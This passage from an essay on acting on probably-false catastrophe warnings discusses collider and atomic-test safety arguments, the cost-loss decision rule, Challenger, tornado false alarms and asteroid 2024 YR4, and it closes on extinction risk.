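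These rates are only a rough guide to how often an argument fails in a way that matters. A dose that is off by just a factor of two can harm a patient, but the conclusion of an argument with a safety margin of a billion can still hold after many errors of that size.

### Igniting the atmosphere

A mistake in an earlier calculation at Los Alamos could have been far worse. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists there wondered whether the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that might set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues set out the answer in a report in 1946, a year after the test. According to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, heated air loses more energy by radiation than the reactions supply, whatever its temperature, so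 the fire is unlikely to spread.

The physicist Adrian Kent examines this episode in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He finds the argument convincing, but points out that the paper mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and asks for further work. The paper thus acknowledged that its model might be too narrow, which is the kind of mistake the designers of Castle Bravo made eight years later.

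In an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone had calculated such a number. In 2000, through an intermediary, he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem. Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large.

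If the calculation was sound, the chance of ignition was effectively zero, so a figure like Compton's could come only from doubts about the calculation. For example, a 3 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition if the calculation was flawed would give three in a million, though there is no sign that Compton reasoned this way.

### Colliders and the end of the world

Physicists have had similar worries about particle accelerators since the 1970s. The Bevalac, at Berkeley, smashed atomic nuclei together, and a few physicists wondered whether this might create an abnormally dense form of matter that would swallow the Earth within seconds. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, reprints the safety committee's one-page report. It dates from May 1979, about five years after the first experiments with light nuclei and two years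 before those with heavy ones. When Kapusta asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office could not find one.

The public argument began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Critics had three main fears:

- A collision might create a tiny black hole, which would grow until it consumed the Earth.
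- Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a collision might tip it into another one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A collision might create a "strangelet", a lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary matter. It might convert every nucleus it touched, until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

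Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to investigate. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted, a collision produced one, and that lump had a negative charge, since a positive one would repel nuclei. The physicists considered all four conditions unlikely.

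They also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been striking the Moon for billions of years. By their count, the Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, compared with the 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei planned at RHIC.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a possible gap in this reasoning. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, whatever it creates flies off at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up before it came to rest. In a collider the two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

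They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would drift into the clouds that form stars, and would later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. This gave an upper bound of about 1 in 50 million on the risk from running RHIC for ten years.

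But Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to limit. Jaffe and colleagues also point out that the argument could fail if strangelets decayed after a bit more than a ten-millionth of a second. Such strangelets would never reach a star, but one made on Earth might last long enough to do harm.

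Both teams also overstated what they had shown. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but Kent noted that their bound allowed a high chance of destroying the Earth during that time. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven team said that bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the claim after Kent criticized it, but as far as he knew, nobody at Brookhaven sought fresh authorization for the collider. A reader who checked only the physics would have missed these mistakes, because they were about what the results meant for safety.

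Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that earlier safety arguments had ignored what Bostrom and others later called the anthropic shadow. They argued instead that if natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, they derived an upper bound of one in a trillion per year on the risk from accelerators.

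Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this argument contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to last long enough for intelligent life as one that forms early, so we can't infer the rate from when the Earth formed.

Ord and colleagues cite the original oversight as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. If Thomas is right that people can learn from their own survival, the flaw may not have been serious. Experts can disagree about whether an argument is sound even after years of scrutiny, which makes it hard to be 99.99% sure that any argument is.

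### Three arguments about black holes

The safety argument about black holes changed more than once before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at CERN. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article critical of the physicists, traces the changes. In 1999 the Brookhaven team, whose calculation assumed three dimensions of space, called a collider powerful enough to make a black hole "a pipe dream". In 2001 other physicists showed that if space had extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second.

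A 2003 CERN safety study accepted that, on this theory, the LHC would make black holes, but said that they would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had predicted this process in 1974, but nobody had observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory of Hawking radiation, wrote with a colleague that it was an open question whether real black holes emit it. He later said that physics would have to be very weird for them not to.

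The article describes how physicists quietly abandoned one argument and presented the next with the same confidence. This is evidence that they were too confident, since the 1999 argument depended on an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to question. It doesn't show bad faith, because scientists who respond honestly to new ideas also replace their arguments.

Giddings and Mangano then asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They began with general reasons to expect evaporation. If colliding particles can form a black hole, quantum theory implies that the black hole can decay back into ordinary particles.

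If that is wrong and black holes do not evaporate, they would probably stay electrically charged. Most would start out with a charge, and the process that normally removes it depends on principles similar to those behind Hawking radiation. Electric forces would then have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, trapping them inside the Earth and the Sun, where they would have been collecting for billions of years without visible harm.

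Giddings and Mangano also considered black holes that are both stable and uncharged. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity becomes much stronger below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the remaining life of the solar system to grow dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays in white dwarfs, which are very dense stars, would have consumed those stars long ago. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies whatever the distance is.

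Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) relied on this work in CERN's official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth, and concluded that there was no basis for concern. The assessment was not an independent check, because Mangano co-wrote both papers and four of the assessment's five authors worked at CERN.

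Ord and colleagues praise the structure of the black hole argument. If one argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, careful refinement might cut that to 1 in 1,000. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, would all fail only one time in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false and defeating all three, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000, which is no better than refining a single argument. Kent makes this point about RHIC, where the evidence from cosmic rays depended partly on the same theory as the other arguments. In the black hole case, the argument about charge is unusual because it is strongest when the argument about evaporation fails.

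Even so, Ord and colleagues concluded that the safety report should not be the final word on the LHC. For illustration, they supposed that the experiment was acceptable only if it caused fewer than 1,000 deaths on average. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would then have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. They did not claim that the collider was dangerous, but they wanted an interdisciplinary group to estimate the missing numbers. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but by the rule of three, a record that short cannot rule out even a risk of several percent a year.

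### Objections to the correction

A flaw could also mean that the experts overestimated the danger. Ord and colleagues agree, but when the reported chance is one in a billion, correcting an overestimate can lower it by at most one in a billion, while correcting an underestimate could raise it by far more. If a report called a catastrophe almost certain, the same doubts would lower the probability.

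Some doubt will always remain, even about whether dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that this doubt is no reason to avoid dropping it, because with no plausible way for a pencil to cause a disaster, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. When there is a plausible way for an action to cause a disaster, other researchers can reduce the doubt by repeating the calculation or reaching the same answer from a different theory. One team can also try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally, and each can criticize the other's work.

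The argument for raising a catastrophe's estimated probability from one in a billion to one in a million might also be wrong. But if it has even a 10% chance of being right, the probability is still about one in ten million.

The least certain number in the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be, yet the result depends heavily on it. In the table, the reported risk is fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

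| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Someone who learns that the argument is worthless should usually go back to the probability they thought right before reading it, even if that was minute. Similarly, Jaffe and colleagues say that the odd assumptions that would make the Moon's survival irrelevant as evidence would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. So it isn't enough for Ord and colleagues to say that a figure below 0.15% needs an argument, because a higher figure needs one too.

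I think this is the best objection to their verdict on the LHC, but it does not apply to every flaw. The theory of extra dimensions undermined the 1999 argument about black holes and also gave physicists a reason to expect a collider to make them. A discovery like that leaves people more worried than they were before they heard any argument. It is also hard to choose a starting probability for an experiment that nobody has done, when physicists have described a way it could go wrong.

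For premise 2, this means that the probability of catastrophe remaining after a calculation is at least the chance that the calculation is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. If each of those is 1 in 1,000, the remaining probability is at least one in a million, however small the calculated figure. One in a million is still only a thousandth of the volcano's annual risk, and the remaining probability could be far smaller for a danger that nobody had good reason to expect.

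## When to act on a warning that is probably false

Someone may still conclude that a warning is probably false after allowing for a short record and for possible mistakes in the experts' calculation. Whether to act on it also depends on how the trouble of taking a precaution compares with the harm it could prevent. People carry umbrellas on days when they expect no rain, because an umbrella is little trouble and a soaking is unpleasant. A few numbers can make this comparison exact.

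### The cost-loss rule

A gardener has seedlings worth $5,000 outdoors, and the forecast gives some probability p of frost. If frost comes and she has done nothing, she loses L = $5,000. Covering the seedlings would take C = $200 worth of work and would avert a share e = 0.8 of that loss.

If she does nothing, her expected loss is p × L. If she covers the seedlings, she pays C whatever happens, and her expected loss from frost falls to p × L × (1 − e). Covering is the better choice when

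C + p × L × (1 − e) < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × L × e > C.

Dividing both sides by L × e gives the *action threshold*, the probability above which a response is worth its cost:

p > C / (L × e).

The gardener's threshold is 200 / (5,000 × 0.8), or 5%, so she should cover the seedlings on a night with a 10% chance of frost, even though frost probably won't come. Over 100 such nights, she would spend $20,000 on covering and lose about $10,000 worth of seedlings. If she never covered them, she would lose about $50,000 worth. Covering them every night therefore leaves her about $20,000 better off, even though it is unnecessary on nine nights in ten. Roulston and Smith (2004) explain in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that meteorologists often make this kind of comparison to work out what a forecast is worth to its users.

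If a warning has a residual probability of 1 in 1,000 and a response would avert the whole loss, the rule justifies responding only if the loss would be more than 1,000 times the cost of the response. A $10,000 precaution is therefore worth taking against a loss of more than $10 million. If the precaution would avert only a tenth of the loss, the loss has to be more than $100 million.

According to Premise 3 of the argument for concern, a response should depend on both probability and stakes. This is correct but incomplete, because two people who agree about both can still reasonably disagree about what to do if one thinks the response would be more burdensome or less effective.

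The rule also depends on what L measures. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, so the expected loss is $300. A $500 insurance policy fails the test if L is measured in dollars, but buying it may still be sensible, because for most families losing the house would be far more than 600 times as bad as losing $500. Money is a good enough measure when the loss is small compared with what people own, but for larger losses L has to measure how bad the loss would be for the people who suffer it.

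### One warning, several responses

Because responses differ in cost and effectiveness, each has its own action threshold.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new food additive would do $20 billion of harm, an expected loss of $20 million. A ban would prevent all of the harm but would cost manufacturers and customers $500 million. Banning the additive now would therefore cost more than the expected loss it averts. A ban would be justified only if the chance of harm were at least 2.5%, which is 25 times the actual chance.

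An inquiry costs $3 million. It has an 80% chance of detecting the danger if the additive is dangerous, and a 1% chance of wrongly condemning the additive if it is harmless. Suppose regulators ban the additive only if the inquiry condemns it, which has about a 1.1% chance. The expected cost of the ban is then about $5.4 million, which brings the total with the inquiry to $8.4 million. This policy averts 80% of the expected loss, or $16 million, so the inquiry is worth its cost.

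If the inquiry condemns the additive, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 7.4%. That is above the threshold for a ban, even though the additive is still probably harmless.

### How much evidence is enough

Anyone who installs sprinklers has to decide how sensitive to make them. The forum post *When should the fire alarm go off* sets out the possible outcomes, which depend on whether there is a fire and whether the sprinklers come on. If they stay off during a fire, the building burns down, but if dust keeps setting them off, they soak the carpets needlessly. A more sensitive system will miss fewer fires but go off more often when there is no fire.

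In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face a similar choice whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

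Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who finds the same reasoning in institutions. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

Under the cost-loss rule, these standards can differ widely. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as keeping a healthy patient in for tests, doctors should test anyone with more than a 1% chance of having one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. If doctors and courts swapped thresholds, many patients would die and many innocent people would be convicted.

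Scientists could report a probability and leave the decision to someone who knows the consequences of each choice. Douglas rejects shielding scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors, because we hold everyone else responsible for considering theirs. But separating the two jobs prevents the stakes from being counted twice. For example, an adviser who thinks the chance of a disaster is 1% might report 10% because the disaster would be so terrible, and an official might then lower the threshold for acting for the same reason.

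### Big bang, low bar

Price's principle is that people should take a worse danger seriously at a lower probability. He wants a slogan for it as memorable as "correlation is not causation", and proposes "Big bang, low bar". The principle follows from the cost-loss rule. If the loss is ten times larger, and the response costs the same and works equally well, the probability threshold for acting is ten times lower.

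His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals called O-rings in the booster rockets had failed in the cold weather. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rockets, had warned their managers that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with temperatures below freezing in the forecast, the engineers concluded that launching would be too dangerous.

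They argued for hours, and at first Thiokol's managers agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected. "When do you want me to launch, next April?" one of them asked. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

NASA's management told the commission that investigated the accident that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, asked NASA engineers for their own estimates, which were about 1 in 100 launches. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay would have been a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, and would have removed the danger. The action threshold is then 1 in 1,000. The engineers' figure is ten times higher than this threshold and management's is a hundred times lower, so whether to launch depended on which of them was right. Both figures were for an ordinary launch, and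 the engineers at Thiokol had specific reasons to think this one was riskier.

The shuttle's record could not settle the disagreement. All 24 flights so far had been safe, but by the rule of three this could exclude only a risk above roughly 12% per flight. Over the whole program the shuttles flew 135 missions, and everyone on board died in two of them. That is about 1 in 68, much closer to the engineers' estimate.

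Price infers that the two sides in such a dispute should have different burdens of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. When someone warns of a catastrophe, wrongly dismissing the warning is the worse mistake, so the heavier burden falls on those who dismiss it. They should estimate how likely they are to be wrong and check whether that chance is low enough given the stakes. If the threshold for action is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, someone who wants to do nothing has to be at least 99.9% sure that the warning is false.

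This is convincing when the response is to investigate, but less so when the response does serious harm, because a ban may fall on something harmless, just as a prison sentence may fall on someone innocent. In the food additive example, someone who opposed the inquiry would have needed to show that the danger was less likely than 1 in 1,000, while someone who wanted an immediate ban would have needed to show that it was at least 25 times more likely than that. So who bears the burden of proof can depend on which response to the warning is being considered.

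Price, writing about artificial intelligence and an editorial in *Nature*, also suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in every 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. A fixed limit leaves out what would have to be given up to meet it. It is also unclear what should count as one "flight" of a new technology.

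Price considers the objection that engineers can rely on objective probabilities, while people who warn of new dangers have to guess. He replies that the difference is one of degree. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and decision-makers often have to rely on imprecise estimates that experts dispute. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it depends on a probability as much as any other choice does. Price recommends listening to the people who know the subject best, and not doubting them just because their message is unwelcome or because others with something to lose attack their motives. This advice helps most when it is clear who the experts are. Boisjoly's team worked for the company that supplied the seals, and few warnings come from people in such a good position to know.

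### A thousand heeded warnings

The NASA official's question about launching in April was unfair to the engineers, who had asked only for warmer weather. But he was right that acting on warnings has drawbacks, and that people who act on every warning will mostly be responding to false ones.

Suppose 1,000 warnings come in, one of them is true, and each gets an inquiry that costs $10 million. The total is

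1,000 × $10 million = $10 billion.

The inquiries are worth it if the true warning concerns a loss of more than $10 billion and the inquiry would let people avert it. If an inquiry had only a 50% chance of finding the danger in time, the loss would have to be more than $20 billion. The cost-loss rule gives the same figures for a single warning with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. The rule therefore already includes the cost of the 999 false alarms, and anyone who has applied it correctly does not have to subtract that cost again.

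The total cost still matters, because the number of warnings is not fixed. If everyone who raises an alarm gets a $10 million inquiry, more people will raise alarms, and the additional alarms will probably be less credible. If there are 10,000 warnings and still only one is true, the inquiries will cost $100 billion. More expensive responses become unaffordable with far fewer warnings. A thousand bans at $500 million each would cost $500 billion.

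Sorting the warnings first makes investigating them much cheaper. If 900 of the 1,000 come from cranks, and someone can identify those from the first page at almost no cost, investigating the remaining 100 costs $1 billion. A rule of dismissing warnings is useful here, provided that it rejects only the kind whose record is bad enough to justify it. But the person sorting the letters may throw out the one true warning because it sounds as strange as the others.

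After many false alarms, people may also stop responding to warnings, a harm the $10 billion doesn't include. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy hears rustling in the bushes and shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day some stay in bed, and they feel smug when there is no wolf. The boy protests that he never said there was one. He had thought the probability was low, but high enough to justify a warning.

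If the boy is right that each warning has a 5% chance of being followed by a wolf, about 19 in 20 will be false alarms. There is a 36% chance that 20 in a row will pass without a wolf. At 95% confidence, the standard behind the rule of three, the villagers would need 59 warnings in a row without a wolf before they could reject his figure as too high. They should check whether wolves come about as often as he says, instead of judging him by whether one came.

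Stating the probability clearly may help people decide whether to act on a warning. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they received a measure of the risk as well as a best guess, though their decisions were still not the best possible.

If false alarms do make people less willing to respond, the best threshold for issuing a warning changes. Roulston and Smith modeled this with a version of the cost-loss problem in which the share of people who comply depends on how readily forecasters warn. In a made-up example, a town has ten damaging storms a year. Preparing for a storm costs $1 million, and a storm that hits an unprepared town costs $50 million. One forecaster warns readily, predicting all ten storms but also issuing 90 false alarms. Another warns sparingly, predicting only seven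 storms and issuing 13 false alarms. In the last column, the town prepares for only half of the first forecaster's warnings but 90% of the second's.

| Forecaster | Warnings a year | Storms covered | Yearly cost if the town always prepares | Yearly cost if false alarms reduce compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns readily | 100 | 10 | $100 million | $300 million |
| Warns sparingly | 20 | 7 | $170 million | $203 million |

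If the town prepares after every warning, the forecaster who warns readily saves it more money. Once false alarms reduce compliance by this much, the one who warns less often does better, even though he misses three storms a year. Either forecaster is better than none, since ten storms without warning would cost $500 million. So the loss of trust could be a good reason to warn less often, but only if it greatly reduces compliance.

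### False alarms about tornadoes

Researchers have tested for this effect with tornado warnings, because the United States issues many of them and most are false. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75% are false alarms. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the weather service aims for a false alarm rate of at most 71%, and that it met this goal in 9 of the 12 years examined.

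A tornado warning that is wrong three times in four can easily be worth heeding, because taking shelter takes a family perhaps an hour and failing to do so could kill them. This is true even though a tornado that does come will miss most of the houses in the warned area.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used data on tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to test whether deaths and injuries were higher in parts of the country where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), they estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, with other factors held constant. They also estimated that a nationwide fall in the share of false alarms over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

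Lim and colleagues reached a different conclusion using four online surveys, conducted in 2016, of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person had taken protective action. People overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and their impression of how often false alarms happened was unrelated to the actual share in their county. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

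Other studies also have conflicting results. Lim and colleagues mention research on winter weather in which fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance, and a tornado study that found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between earlier false alarms and people's expectations of taking shelter. But they also describe a survey of 804 people in which the actual share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people acted. In another study, both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the weather service and people's intention to respond to future warnings. Warning less often may therefore fail to restore trust if it means missing more tornadoes.

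Deaths and injuries matter most, which favors Simmons and Sutter's approach. But places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their statistics did not capture. The surveys relied on what people remembered or said they had done, and could not include anyone who had died after ignoring a warning. In Lim and colleagues' sample, the average county had a false-alarm share of 87% or 88%, so the study largely compared high shares with even higher ones. The effect is probably real in some circumstances, but its size is uncertain.

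Even if Simmons and Sutter are right, forecasters should not necessarily issue fewer warnings. They found that false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the weather service could not save lives by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

Forecasters may have tried the first of these. Bewley and colleagues found that the service detected fewer tornadoes in advance and gave people less notice after 2011, a year of deadly tornadoes, including one in Joplin, Missouri. They could not establish the cause, but cite academic work suggesting that forecasters had become more reluctant to warn because they wanted to reduce false alarms. The share of false alarms fell only slightly.

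How an agency handles a false alarm may matter as much as how many it issues. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, Mackie (2023) writes that if people understand why a single alarm was false, they will usually respond just as well to the next one. Over time, though, warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at getting people to act early.

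The evidence on tornadoes may understate the problem for warnings of catastrophe. About one tornado warning in four comes true, and people in the region see the wreckage, but when a catastrophe has never happened, people see only the false alarms. Responding to a warning of catastrophe can also require far more of people than sheltering in a basement for an hour. The American swine flu program of 1976, for example, involved mass vaccination against an epidemic that never came.

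### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting the Earth

People can reduce these costs by starting with an inexpensive step and doing more only if the evidence gets stronger. Astronomers recently did this with the asteroid 2024 YR4.

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December 2024. On 27 January 2025, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network notifies the United Nations. According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), the network sent its formal warning two days later. It was the first such warning, although the procedure was more than ten years old. Strickland (2026) reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* that the estimate then rose as high as 3.1%, for an impact on 22 December 2032. Further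 observations from telescopes on the ground and in space soon ruled out an impact with the Earth.

The rise to 3.1% did not mean that anybody had made a mistake. If an asteroid could be in any of 100 equally likely places on the day it passes, and the Earth is in one of them, the chance of an impact is 1%. If new observations rule out 67 of the places, but not the Earth's, the chance rises to about 3%. The next observations will most likely rule out the Earth's place too, and the chance will drop to zero.

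If astronomers' estimates are sound, up to a third of the asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact should go on to reach 3%, and 97% of those should then miss. People who follow the news of such an asteroid will see the danger grow and then vanish, and may suspect that the astronomers exaggerated, even though sound estimates would produce the same pattern.

By June 2025 there was a new concern, a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. Strickland writes that people on Earth would have been in no significant physical danger, but debris might have threatened satellites or astronauts on the lunar surface. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see the asteroid again, but Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope and found it, extremely faint, on 18 and 26 February 2026. Their observations showed that it would miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres.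 ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) confirmed that the danger had passed. Farnocchia's *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (September 2026) gives the asteroid's diameter as about 61 metres and reports that the February observations rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

The alarm was false, but the response used few resources compared with what an asteroid of this size could destroy in a city. Astronomers used telescope time, and officials received a notice. Nobody had to evacuate a city or launch a spacecraft to push the asteroid off course. The agreed threshold also helped, because nobody had to decide in the middle of a scare whether a 1% chance of impact, and so a 99% chance of a miss, was enough to tell governments.

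Waiting can be the right choice even when the probability is already above the threshold for a costly response. Suppose an asteroid has a 3.1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, and that a $1 billion mission launched now would certainly deflect it. The mission passes the cost-loss test easily, since the expected loss is $3.1 billion. But suppose new observations will soon show for certain whether the asteroid is going to hit, and that a mission launched after them would still work 90% of the time. Someone who waits has a 3.1% chance of needing the mission, and in that case also a 10% chance that it will fail. The expected cost of waiting is

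0.031 × ($1 billion + 0.1 × $100 billion) ≈ $0.34 billion,

about a third of the cost of launching now. If the later mission would work only half the time, the expected cost of waiting rises to about $1.6 billion, and it is better to launch at once.

Gradual responses therefore work best when better evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. Astronomers had almost eight years before the possible impact, a well-tested theory of orbits, and telescopes that could settle the question. An engineer with a worrying memo about a launch the next morning has none of these, but he can still ask for a delay.

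## How a total loss differs from an everyday risk

If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had been heading for a city, people elsewhere could have taken in refugees, paid for rebuilding and searched the sky harder for the next asteroid. A *total loss* leaves nobody to do any of this. Human extinction is the clearest example, and premise 4 of the argument for concern is that extinction is bad enough for a residual probability of about 1 in 1,000 to matter. This premise needs defending because people learn to handle risk from fires, crashes and illnesses, and most of the methods that work for those risks depend on somebody surviving.

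### Why everyday risks are manageable

An insurance company that covers a million houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, should expect 1,000 fires, and the actual number will very probably be between 935 and 1,065. No owner knows whose house will burn, but the company can predict its total payout closely, so it can stay in business by charging each owner slightly more than the expected loss. The table shows the conditions that make this possible and how each one changes when the danger is extinction.

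| Feature | House fires | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Many repetitions | About 1,000 fires a year | It can happen only once |
| Independent cases | One house can burn while the rest stand | Everyone dies together |
| Survivors who learn | Investigators find the cause and builders change their methods | Nobody is left to investigate |
| Insurance and compensation | Owners whose houses are safe pay for the others | Nobody is left to pay or to receive the money |

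People can still learn about extinction risks from near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and from smaller disasters of the same kind. They can also live through many separate risks of extinction, but only until one of them happens.

The loss of independence matters even if the expected number of deaths stays the same. Imagine a disease that gives each of the world's 8 billion people a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. About 8 million people will die, give or take a few thousand. Now imagine a machine that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everybody and otherwise does no harm. Its expected death toll is

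0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million,

the same as for the disease. Each person's own risk is the same too. But the disease leaves 7.992 billion people to bury the dead and look for a cure, while the machine will probably kill nobody and may leave nobody.

If the machine ran once a year for a century, the chance of extinction would be

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

With a constant population, that is about 760 million expected deaths.

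It is less clear that expected deaths are the right measure. The usual defence of expected value, that results even out over many cases as they do for the insurance company, does not apply to a machine that can destroy the world only once. Another defence does not depend on repetition. Someone who would pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the disease has at least as good a reason to pay $1,000 to escape the machine, and so does everybody else. This suggests that 8 million expected deaths is a reasonable minimum for how seriously to take the machine. That figure leaves out whatever is bad about extinction beyond the deaths of people alive at the time.

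### Is it absurd to multiply?

Dar and colleagues put the risk that Brookhaven's collider would destroy the Earth at no more than about 1 in 50 million over ten years. Kent compares this to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But the collider disaster would have killed everyone alive, about 6 billion people at the time, so the bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest of the Brookhaven team's revised bounds allows up to 60,000.

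Kent asks readers to imagine that the collider was certain to kill exactly 120 people, perhaps through a radiation leak. He thinks politicians would clearly never have approved it. He then uses two principles to argue that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. The first is that sensible communities are risk averse, which means they prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, as people do when they buy insurance. The second is that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as the death of one.

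Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel and helped derive the bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent reports no argument for this. One possible argument is that the bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. If the standard theory is right, the actual risk is zero, and so is the expected number of deaths. Kent accepts this but replies that an upper limit is reassuring only if people would go ahead knowing the risk was that high. That seems right when the limit is the only evidence, but the Brookhaven team also had theoretical arguments, which Kent deliberately leaves aside.

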